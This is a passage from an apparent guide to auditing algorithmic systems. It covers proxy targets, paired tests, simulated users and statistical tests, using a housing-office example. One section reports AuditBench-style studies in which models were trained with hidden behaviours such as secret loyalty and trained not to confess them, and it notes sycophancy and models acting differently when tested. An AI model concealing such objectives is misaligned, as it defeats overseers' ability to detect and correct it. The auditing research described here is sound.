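The auditor can run the tests herself or verify tests the company has run. Lam and colleagues prefer verification. It is cheaper for large companies with their own audit teams, and they argue that an auditor who has run the tests cannot judge them impartially. They acknowledge that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Their experience comes from BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits and produced 16% of the New York reports in the sample that Gerchick and colleagues studied. Given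 the random scores, one might want a verifier to at least trace some of the figures back to real applicants.

A maturity matrix gives partial credit instead. Each row is a practice and each column is a level of development. For the housing office's change log, level 0 might mean that nobody records changes, level 1 that the developer sends an occasional email, level 2 that there is a complete log, and level 3 that someone also retests the system after every entry. A manager can see from the matrix what to improve next. Averaging the rows is risky, because an office with excellent records and no way to complain could come out as "fairly mature". A matrix seems the better fit for management practices, which develop gradually. The auditor should keep a pass mark for a claim such as the 48-hour promise, where failure leaves someone in danger.

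### Undisclosed, untrue or inadequate

However the auditor grades the documents, she should distinguish three results that call for different evidence and different remedies. The housing office's promise that the top 20% of applicants get a caseworker within 48 hours can serve as an example.

If the office publishes no waiting times and won't provide any, the auditor records the result as "undisclosed". She can't infer that the times are bad, just as the students in New York couldn't infer that an employer without a report was breaking the law. She reports what she asked for, whom she asked and what they answered.

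If the office publishes a figure of 96% and its own contact records show 85% for the same months, the published figure is untrue, though not necessarily a lie. The auditor needs the records to establish this, and she should give the office a chance to explain, in case the two figures cover different months.

The statement may also be true while the practice it describes is inadequate. Perhaps caseworkers do ring 96% of these applicants within 48 hours, but only once, at eleven in the morning, and close the case if nobody picks up. The auditor would find no false statement by comparing the documents with the records. To call the practice inadequate, she has to show that it falls short of a standard, which is why she wrote hers down beforehand.

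### The audit-washing objection

Critics object that this paperwork invites audit washing, and some of the New York reports support that objection. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

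More auditing doesn't necessarily help. Lam and colleagues cite what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls the "regress of mistrust", in which people stop trusting the company, then stop trusting its auditor, and so demand an audit of the auditor. In New York, auditors reported on the tools, city officials reviewed those reports, and the state comptroller reviewed the officials.

Defenders of documentation reply that a written statement creates liability. California's SB-53, which covers the largest AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published safety framework. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. But liability can also encourage companies to write less. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation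 under the Californian law, and a company that has said only that it "may consider" a pause can't easily violate that commitment. In New York, *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a missing audit at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost an employer far more, so keeping quiet may be cheaper. The threat of liability probably works best where the law also specifies what the document must contain.

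Documents also give testers something to test, and here the New York record is more encouraging. The researchers could expose the random scores only because the audits had to be published, and the comptroller's staff found their 17 potential problems in material that anyone could have read. The city lacked people who would read it carefully and then look at the tools. DLA Piper reports that the department has since agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. In September 2026 the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build its cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

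## Checking what the system is really aiming at

The housing auditor knows from the documents that the office promised "help first for those in most need". She also knows from the developer's training report that the scoring model learned to predict how much the city will spend on shelter for a household over the next twelve months. Shelter spending often rises with need, but not always, so she has to find out which one the ranking follows when they diverge.

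People use the word "objective" loosely, and an auditor should keep four things apart.

| | In the housing case | Where the auditor looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Help first for those in most need | Website, leaflets, contract |
| Target variable | Recorded shelter costs over the next year | Training report |
| Objective that the behaviour suggests | Unknown until she tests | Rankings of real and made-up applications |
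| Interest the system serves | Possibly the city's shelter budget | Budgets, minutes, interviews |

The remedy depends on where the mismatch is. If the purpose and the target variable differ, the developer picked the wrong thing to predict, and making the model more accurate won't fix the mismatch. If the target is right but the rankings don't follow it, the model learned badly. A system can also work exactly as its developer intended but mainly benefit the developer, as SABRE did for American Airlines.

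### How to test a proxy

The test has three steps.

1. Name the proxy. The auditor completes the sentence "The system predicts X, and the office treats X as a measure of Y." Here X is recorded shelter costs and Y is need.
2. Find cases where the two diverge. She asks who has great need and low recorded costs, and who has the reverse. The people who produce the records, such as shelter staff, usually know.
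3. See which one the system follows. If she has real data, she takes people with the same score and compares their need. If she can only submit test cases, she submits pairs that differ in X but not in Y.

An auditor can't tell from most applications whether the system ranks by need or by cost, because the two agree and would produce the same ranking. If the auditor tests only typical cases, they will find nothing wrong.

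### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known test of this kind concerned a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the algorithm's use at a large academic hospital. They had its scores, its insurance data inputs, its target variable and the patients' medical records. Their sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

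The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help them. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, so patients with the same score should have been about equally ill, whatever their race. In symbols,

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

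where R is the score, H is a measure of illness, and E is the average over all patients of that race with that score. The researchers first measured illness by counting active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

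When the researchers compared cost instead of illness, the difference almost vanished. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care such as transport and time off work, worse treatment by doctors, and lower trust in them. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so an auditor who only checked the inputs for race would have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have missed it too, because cost is reliable and easy to measure.

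To estimate the gap's effect, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% comes from this simulation, though people often quote it as the result of choosing a better target. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Switching from total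 cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled their share, a large effect but well short of the simulated one. The switch also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, with its top group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

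The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two sides tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This was an outside audit, although it needed more than black-box access. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers who work only from a system's outputs can document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. But such an audit does not always need so many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible target variables on a small sample. On similar health-care data, it identified the biased variable using data from 1,024 patients.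 The method still requires data on each possible target, which an office that has recorded only costs won't have.

### The same test on the housing score

The city records a shelter cost only when a shelter admits someone. If a full shelter turns a family away and they sleep in their car, the city records no shelter cost for them. The scoring model may have learned from such cases to predict low costs for people who have been turned away.

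The auditor talks to shelter staff and lists cases where need and cost don't match. Families with a past refusal and a woman hiding from a violent partner at a friend's flat have high need but low recorded costs. A large family that is already safe in an expensive shelter unit has lower need but high recorded costs.

She then writes 50 pairs of applications. In each pair, both households face eviction in six days and have two young children. One spent two months in a city shelter last year, and the other asked for a place but the shelter was full. Caseworkers who don't see the scores judge the two equally urgent. Suppose that in 38 pairs only the household that stayed in the shelter clears the cut-off, and that the reverse never happens. The ranking then tracks recorded costs, or something very close to them, at the expense of need.

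Made-up applications can't show how many real families this affects, so she also repeats the health-care comparison on past cases. She takes 100 applicants with a past refusal and 100 without one, all with scores just under the cut-off, and asks caseworkers which belong in the most urgent fifth. If they pick 60 from the first group and 20 from the second, the same score goes with more urgent need in the first group.

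She should not accept an accuracy test against next year's shelter costs as an answer, because a family that ranks low may again find the shelter full and cost the city nothing, which would make the low score look correct.

The developer could train the model to predict something else, such as caseworkers' ratings of need or the number of nights a household spends without a safe place to sleep. Both are also proxies. Caseworkers have prejudices, and people may not report every night they sleep in a car. The auditor should run the same test on whatever replaces cost.

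### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies face a similar choice of target, because they can easily record what people click on but rarely ask people what they want to see. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well engagement reflected users' own preferences.

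Researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and pre-registered their hypotheses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

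As in the housing case, the average concealed a failure of the proxy, here engagement, in one kind of case, political tweets. Over all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers usually vary). For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

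Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. About as many tweets attacked those opponents as before. So what people say they want is also an imperfect target, at least for anyone who hopes a feed will expose people to other views.

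The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study can only show what the algorithm selected in February 2023. Finding out whether that selection changes anyone's politics would require measuring its effects.

### Language models and their specifications

Naming a single target variable is harder for a chatbot, which answers questions about everything from poetry to first aid. Outside auditors can instead compare its answers with its developer's published specification. *SpecEval*, whose method was discussed under choosing a standard, tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts. For three developers with published rules, it used each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's model complied with 82% of its developer's rules, OpenAI's with 76%, and Google's with 64%.

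The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these percentages do not measure how often the models comply in everyday use. The Google rules date from 2022 and concern an earlier system called Sparrow. Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

The judges also sometimes applied rules too literally. Under OpenAI's specification, models should help prevent imminent harm, but with generic advice and a disclaimer instead of detailed instructions. Several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them down for it. The wording of the rule is probably at fault. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the failures before reporting a failure rate.

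OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) used 596 prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. One prompt sets the model up as a bot that may reply only with a single haiku, then has a user ask for three. A grading model scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed only if its median score was 6 or 7. The older GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

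Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes in the specification since the older models were trained, and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are simple, everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. The researchers checked the grading notes against human judgements, but an outside auditor would want to repeat the test with another company's model as grader.

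A system could comply perfectly with its specification and still have a hidden aim. Chan points out that a developer who built in something objectionable, such as a secret loyalty to a particular person, would be unlikely to publish it in the specification. Testing the system against the specification would then miss the loyalty, because no rule would cover it.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle the objective

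An auditor might hope to skip the documents and work out a system's objective just by watching it. Suppose three people apply to the housing office. Ana faces eviction tomorrow and spent two months in a shelter last year. Ben has a month left in his flat and spent a week in a shelter. Carla also faces eviction tomorrow, but the shelter turned her away. The system ranks Ana first, Ben second and Carla last. At least three explanations fit:

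| What the system might be aiming at | How well it pursues that aim | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Highest recorded costs first | Perfectly | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Greatest need first | It underrates anyone without a shelter record | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Greatest need last | It underrates the same people, and also puts everyone in reverse order | Ana, Ben, Carla |

The third explanation is absurd, but nothing in the ranking rules it out.

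Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ng and Russell described one form of ambiguity in 2000. Many reward functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent is trying to achieve) fit the agent's behaviour, even if it makes no mistakes. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If a system ranks cases by need score, for example, doubling every score or adding ten to each leaves the ranking unchanged. Observers can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity by watching the agent in enough different situations.

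Mistakes cause a worse problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more observation cannot remove it. They were writing about how machines might learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent. Let R be the agent's reward function and π its policy, meaning what it does in every situation. A "planner" p turns the reward function into the policy, with whatever skill or bias the agent has:

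p(R) = π

An observer sees only a system's policy π, not its reward function R or the planner p that turns R into π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π. Without assumptions about p, the observer can therefore conclude nothing about R.

The usual solution is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help. One of the simplest accounts of any agent is that it gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, which is useless. For every sensible account, there is also one of similar length in which the agent has the opposite goal and consistently acts against it. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because the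 length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions that observation can't supply.

The housing auditor can check the training report, which names shelter costs as the target. That makes the first explanation much more likely than the others, though it makes no difference to Carla which one is true. The auditor should still report what she observed, such as that a shelter record determined the result in 38 of 50 pairs, and avoid writing that the system "wants" to save money.

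With large language models, auditors can learn less about the system's objectives from the documents, because training can produce behaviour that the developer did not intend. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. According to *SpecEval*, OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback.

### Searching for a planted objective

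Researchers can measure how well auditors find undisclosed objectives by planting one in a model and letting them look for it. Anthropic ran such an exercise with teams of auditors in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts.

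The auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After every investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that steers the model's internal computations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
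| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes many fragments of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Access to the models' internals helped only modestly. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder models, they had little effect or made results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could ignore or misread good evidence from a tool.

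These results are encouraging for outside auditors, with some reservations. The best techniques count as black-box, but they require control over the format of the input, which a normal chat window doesn't offer. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With raw-text continuation, the agent found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them. When models had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, raw-text continuation lost most of its advantage over ordinary chat. The agent also knew there was something to find and was allowed ten guesses. A real auditor doesn't know whether a hidden objective exists, and a report in which nine of ten findings were false would not be a good one.

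In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases in clinical language models and gave an auditing agent ten examples of biased answers to start from. The agent identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it without looking inside the model (a correlation of 0.79). An outside auditor will therefore probably miss biases that affect a model's decisions but never appear in what it writes. Models that behave differently when they detect a test are also hard to audit.

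### Who chose the objective

Even if the developer retrains the housing model to follow need and it passes every test, the auditor still has to ask whose interests the system serves. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In the paper's example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, learns that it is polarising his users, and carries on. The system does what he wants, so better engineering won't solve the problem. Korinek and Balwit look to laws, markets and social norms instead.

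Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to examine this directly. They worry about "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks the resulting system for technical faults, and the public receives the choice back with an auditor's approval. Their power test consists of four questions:

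1. Who defined the problem? The auditor identifies who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, which proxies they used and what would happen without the system.
2. Who controls the system? She finds out who owns the data and the model, and whether the institution could change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential services.
3. Who gets the benefits and who bears the errors? A system may save an office money by leaving applicants to gather documents, wait and appeal.
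4. Who can contest the decision? She checks that people can correct their data, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, so they see no need for a new regulator. They would apply the test only to systems that affect important matters such as work, health, welfare or policing.

Ragnedda and Ruiu anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others, since an auditor has no democratic mandate and a city may properly want to reduce its shelter costs. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly allow that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for the health-care algorithm, because the care programme existed partly to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators, courts or affected communities, but reply that an AI system's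 objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical detail protects it from scrutiny. The test is meant to make that choice visible and assign responsibility for it.

The reply works for the factual parts of the test. Who chose the target, what else they considered and who saves money are matters of record, and an auditor can report them without taking sides. The reply is weaker where the auditor has to judge whether the reasons for a choice were good enough, because people who agree on the facts may still disagree about that. She can report the reasons and leave that judgment to someone with the authority to make it.

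In the housing case, the auditor might find that the developer proposed shelter costs as the target because the city already had the figures, that a manager approved them in a single meeting, and that nobody compared them with another target. She might also find that the office must pay for any retraining under the contract. With those facts in the report, the city council can decide whether the system should reduce shelter spending or put those in most need first, and change either the target or the promise.

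## Testing how the system treats people

The housing auditor has evidence that the ranking follows past shelter costs, but she doesn't yet know whether it treats people in equal need equally. The third claim in her register is that the same facts get the same treatment, however well the applicant writes. She can test this by submitting invented applications or studying the records of real applicants. For systems that respond to a user's history, such as video feeds, auditors also invent users.

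### Paired tests

A paired test of the third claim works like the old tests of landlords, except that the auditor varies the quality of the English instead of the applicant's race. The steps are:

1. She writes an application in fluent English whose facts put it near the cut-off. An application that clears easily would tell her little, because both versions would clear.
2. She rewrites it in clumsy English and asks two caseworkers to list the facts in each version. If their lists differ, she rewrites it again.
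3. She assigns invented names at random and submits both versions through the web form on the same day.
4. She records which versions clear the cut-off and counts the pairs in which only one does.
5. She also submits control pairs, in which the two applications are identical, to see how often the system splits a pair for no reason.

Testing a language model this way takes little work, because a program can send tens of thousands of requests. The housing test takes more, because staff have to write and check realistic pairs of applications. A fake application in the live queue could also take a caseworker away from a family in danger, so the office would have to provide a test copy of the system or remove the fakes before anyone acts on them.

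The typical error is a pair that differs in more than the auditor intended. Names that signal race can also signal social class, for example. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes one such error in the researchers' own work. When they reworded their instructions to several language models, the ratings of Black-named applicants seemed to shift by 0.32 relative to those of White-named applicants. But the two groups contained different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01.

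### A paired audit of hiring models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran paired tests on 14 large language models. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

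| Model | Released | Callback gap in percentage points (plus favours White names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (may be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (may be chance) |

In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured them by slightly more. Of 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women.

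A pair in which both candidates get the same answer contributes nothing to the gap, so the researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the split pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to only the White-named candidate in b = 953 pairs and to only the Black-named candidate in c = 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. The test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

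If the model treated the names alike, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The four pairs written for one advertisement tend to get similar answers, so the researchers also calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

Gao and colleagues hypothesize that developers' later training pushed the models away from the bias in their source text, then past neutrality, and in some cases back towards it. The panel contains only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak for the earliest models.

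Vohra and Ravikiran got a different result when they tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

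The two audits conflict less than they appear to. In the hiring ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran also found a slight advantage for Black names, of 0.047 points on the five-point scale, but it was too small to remain statistically significant after the correction. They tested mostly newer models and averaged the results over all five, whereas Gao and colleagues reported each model separately. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

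Other audits have found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews several, including one in which, across 42 prompt templates, models gave the least favourable advice when the name was one associated with Black women. Together, these results suggest that an auditor has to test the version, prompt and form of answer that the deployer uses, rather than rely on someone else's audit of "language models in hiring".

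### Simulated users

A hiring model can evaluate each application separately, but a video feed depends on what the user has already watched. To audit a feed, the auditor creates accounts and builds up a viewing history for each.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations. For each test, they ran two new accounts at the same time through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. In one test, the control account watched every video once, while the other watched videos on chosen subjects, such as food or pets, twice. The researchers then compared what TikTok showed the two accounts. To avoid mistaking ordinary variation for personalisation, they also ran two accounts that behaved identically, and found that the hashtags in the two feeds overlapped by only 10% on average.

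This work takes a lot of labour. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on it over five months. TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up there. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, covered only four topics in one location over ten days, and people had to monitor the accounts throughout.

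Using fake accounts also raises legal and ethical problems. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes a study in which 102 fake accounts connected with more than eight thousand Facebook users, who didn't know the accounts were fake. The paper recommends that researchers get ethical review for such work and tell users afterwards. Accounts that only watch and scroll deceive fewer people, but they may still break the platform's terms of service.

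Simulated users often behave too simply. The accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* each had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several. A platform may also fail to record what the accounts do. Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok and found almost complete watch histories, but no record of likes and follows for most accounts. Their tests of liking and following may therefore have measured the effect of actions that the recommendation system never received.

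In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more realistic by having a language model control them. In November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts on X, 80 for each of 14 personas they had written with a background and political outlook. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, based on what the persona would do. The researchers kept the original profile for 20 of each persona's accounts, and changed the apparent location in another 20, the apparent age in 20 and the apparent gender in 20.

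Because all 80 accounts followed the same instructions, the researchers could test X's response to a profile separately from its response to behaviour. This is hard with real people, because a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old usually also click on different things. The researchers argue that any quirks in the language model cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't prove that real people of that age and outlook would see the same posts.

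The housing system scores each application without tracking the applicant's clicks, so its auditor doesn't need simulated users. She would need them if the office added a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

### Data donated by real users

Real users can also give the auditor records of how a system has treated them. As Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Each participant requests a copy and chooses which parts to donate. The researchers remove identifying details and convert the files into a common format. They can also link the files to the same participant's survey answers.

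*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such data to audit how Uber sets drivers' pay in the UK. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. It also stopped showing drivers the fare. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested the data for drivers who signed up, and 258 of them contributed records of more than 1.5 million trips. Drivers also helped choose the questions.

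The project took two years. Uber's replies typically contained 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number linking a trip to its payment, so the researchers matched trips to payments by time. They also could not calculate Uber's share of fares for the year before dynamic pricing, because of a change in Uber's records. Zhao and colleagues warn that companies can change the contents of these files at any time, and that the files may include private messages from people who never agreed to take part.

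The most common source of error is that donors differ from people who don't donate. The Uber drivers had sought out an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most drivers. People who agree to donate also often drop out before they do. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate data. About 80% were willing, but only a third of those managed it.

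Dropping out doesn't always distort the sample. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 of 767 people donated data, and they had used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't donate. But all 767 were established ChatGPT users, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general.

Binns and colleagues also could not establish that dynamic pricing had lowered drivers' pay. Hourly pay fell after dynamic pricing began, but passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time.

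A housing auditor could invite applicants to donate their records, perhaps through a tenants' union. People who had waited weeks for help would probably be more eager to join than people a caseworker had called the next day. So she could use the records to find problems worth testing, but not to estimate how common those problems are.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

The auditor sees only a sample of what the system does, whichever kind of data she uses, so she has to decide how much evidence would justify a verdict. In the hypothesis test that Cen and Alur propose, she presumes that a null hypothesis is true until the evidence is strong enough to reject it, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to reject it.

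Let r be the true share of pairs in which only the fluent application clears the cut-off. The housing auditor set her threshold at 5%. If she presumes that the system complies, her hypotheses are

H₀: r ≤ 5%, H₁: r > 5%

If she presumes it doesn't, she swaps them. Suppose she submits 300 independent pairs and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting her presumption.

| Pairs in which only the fluent version clears | She presumes the system complies | She presumes it does not |
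|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | It passes | It passes |
| 9 to 21 | It passes | It fails |
| 22 or more | It fails | It fails |

With 10 such pairs, or 3.3%, whether the system passes depends on which of the two presumptions the auditor uses. If the true rate were just over 5%, she would still see 10 or fewer about 11% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a breach.

The presumption also affects how much a provider will disclose. If the auditor presumes compliance, the provider benefits from handing over as little data as possible, because she can't reject the presumption without evidence. If she presumes non-compliance, the provider has to supply enough data to clear itself. Presuming non-compliance makes sense where the provider holds the records and other people suffer from its errors. But a fair system can fail the audit if it's used at a small office with too few cases to show that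 it complies.

In the housing audit, who bears the burden of proof could depend on how the verdict will be used. An auditor who publicly accuses the office of unequal treatment should have to prove it. If the office wants her to certify that the system is safe for people fleeing violence, it is reasonable to make the office prove that. In either case, she should record the presumption in the dated register, beside the thresholds.

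New York's hiring law requires enough data for a statistically significant audit but doesn't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm one. If an auditor's null hypothesis is that a tool is unbiased, and it is, the auditor could keep collecting data without ever reaching a significant result.

An auditor can, however, show that any difference is smaller than a limit she set in advance. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for their hiring rankings. An earlier study had found that models ranked some minority applicants 0.067 places lower. After adding 12,000 ranked candidates to their data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty larger than 0.052 places. For lending and triage, they had too little data to rule out a penalty of 0.067, so they did not claim there was none.

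### Impact ratios and sample size

To compare whole groups, the auditor can use the impact ratio from New York's hiring audits, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the most favoured group's rate. If the system rates 50% of fluent applications as urgent and 40% of clumsy ones, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. This is the minimum under the four-fifths rule, which *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a precise audit standard.

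The same gap in percentage points can produce very different ratios. In the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with Black-sounding names got callbacks about 6.5% of the time and those with White-sounding names about 9.7%, a ratio of 0.67. Rates of 56.8% and 60% are also 3.2 points apart, but their ratio is 0.95. An auditor should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

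She also needs enough cases to distinguish a real gap from chance. Suppose the fluent and clumsy applications are two separate sets instead of matched pairs, with true rates p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4. The number she needs in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting gaps in either direction. The other constant, z₂ = 0.84, gives her 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The calculation is

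n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385

So she needs about 385 applications per group. To detect a gap of 50% against 45%, she would need about 1,560.

Matched pairs are usually more efficient. If only the fluent version clears in 15% of pairs and only the clumsy version clears in 5%, the gap is again ten points, but about 155 pairs are enough.

Detecting a gap is easier than showing that a system breaks the four-fifths rule. If 385 applications per group produced rates of 50% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor could report unequal treatment, but she couldn't say whether the true ratio was above or below 0.8.

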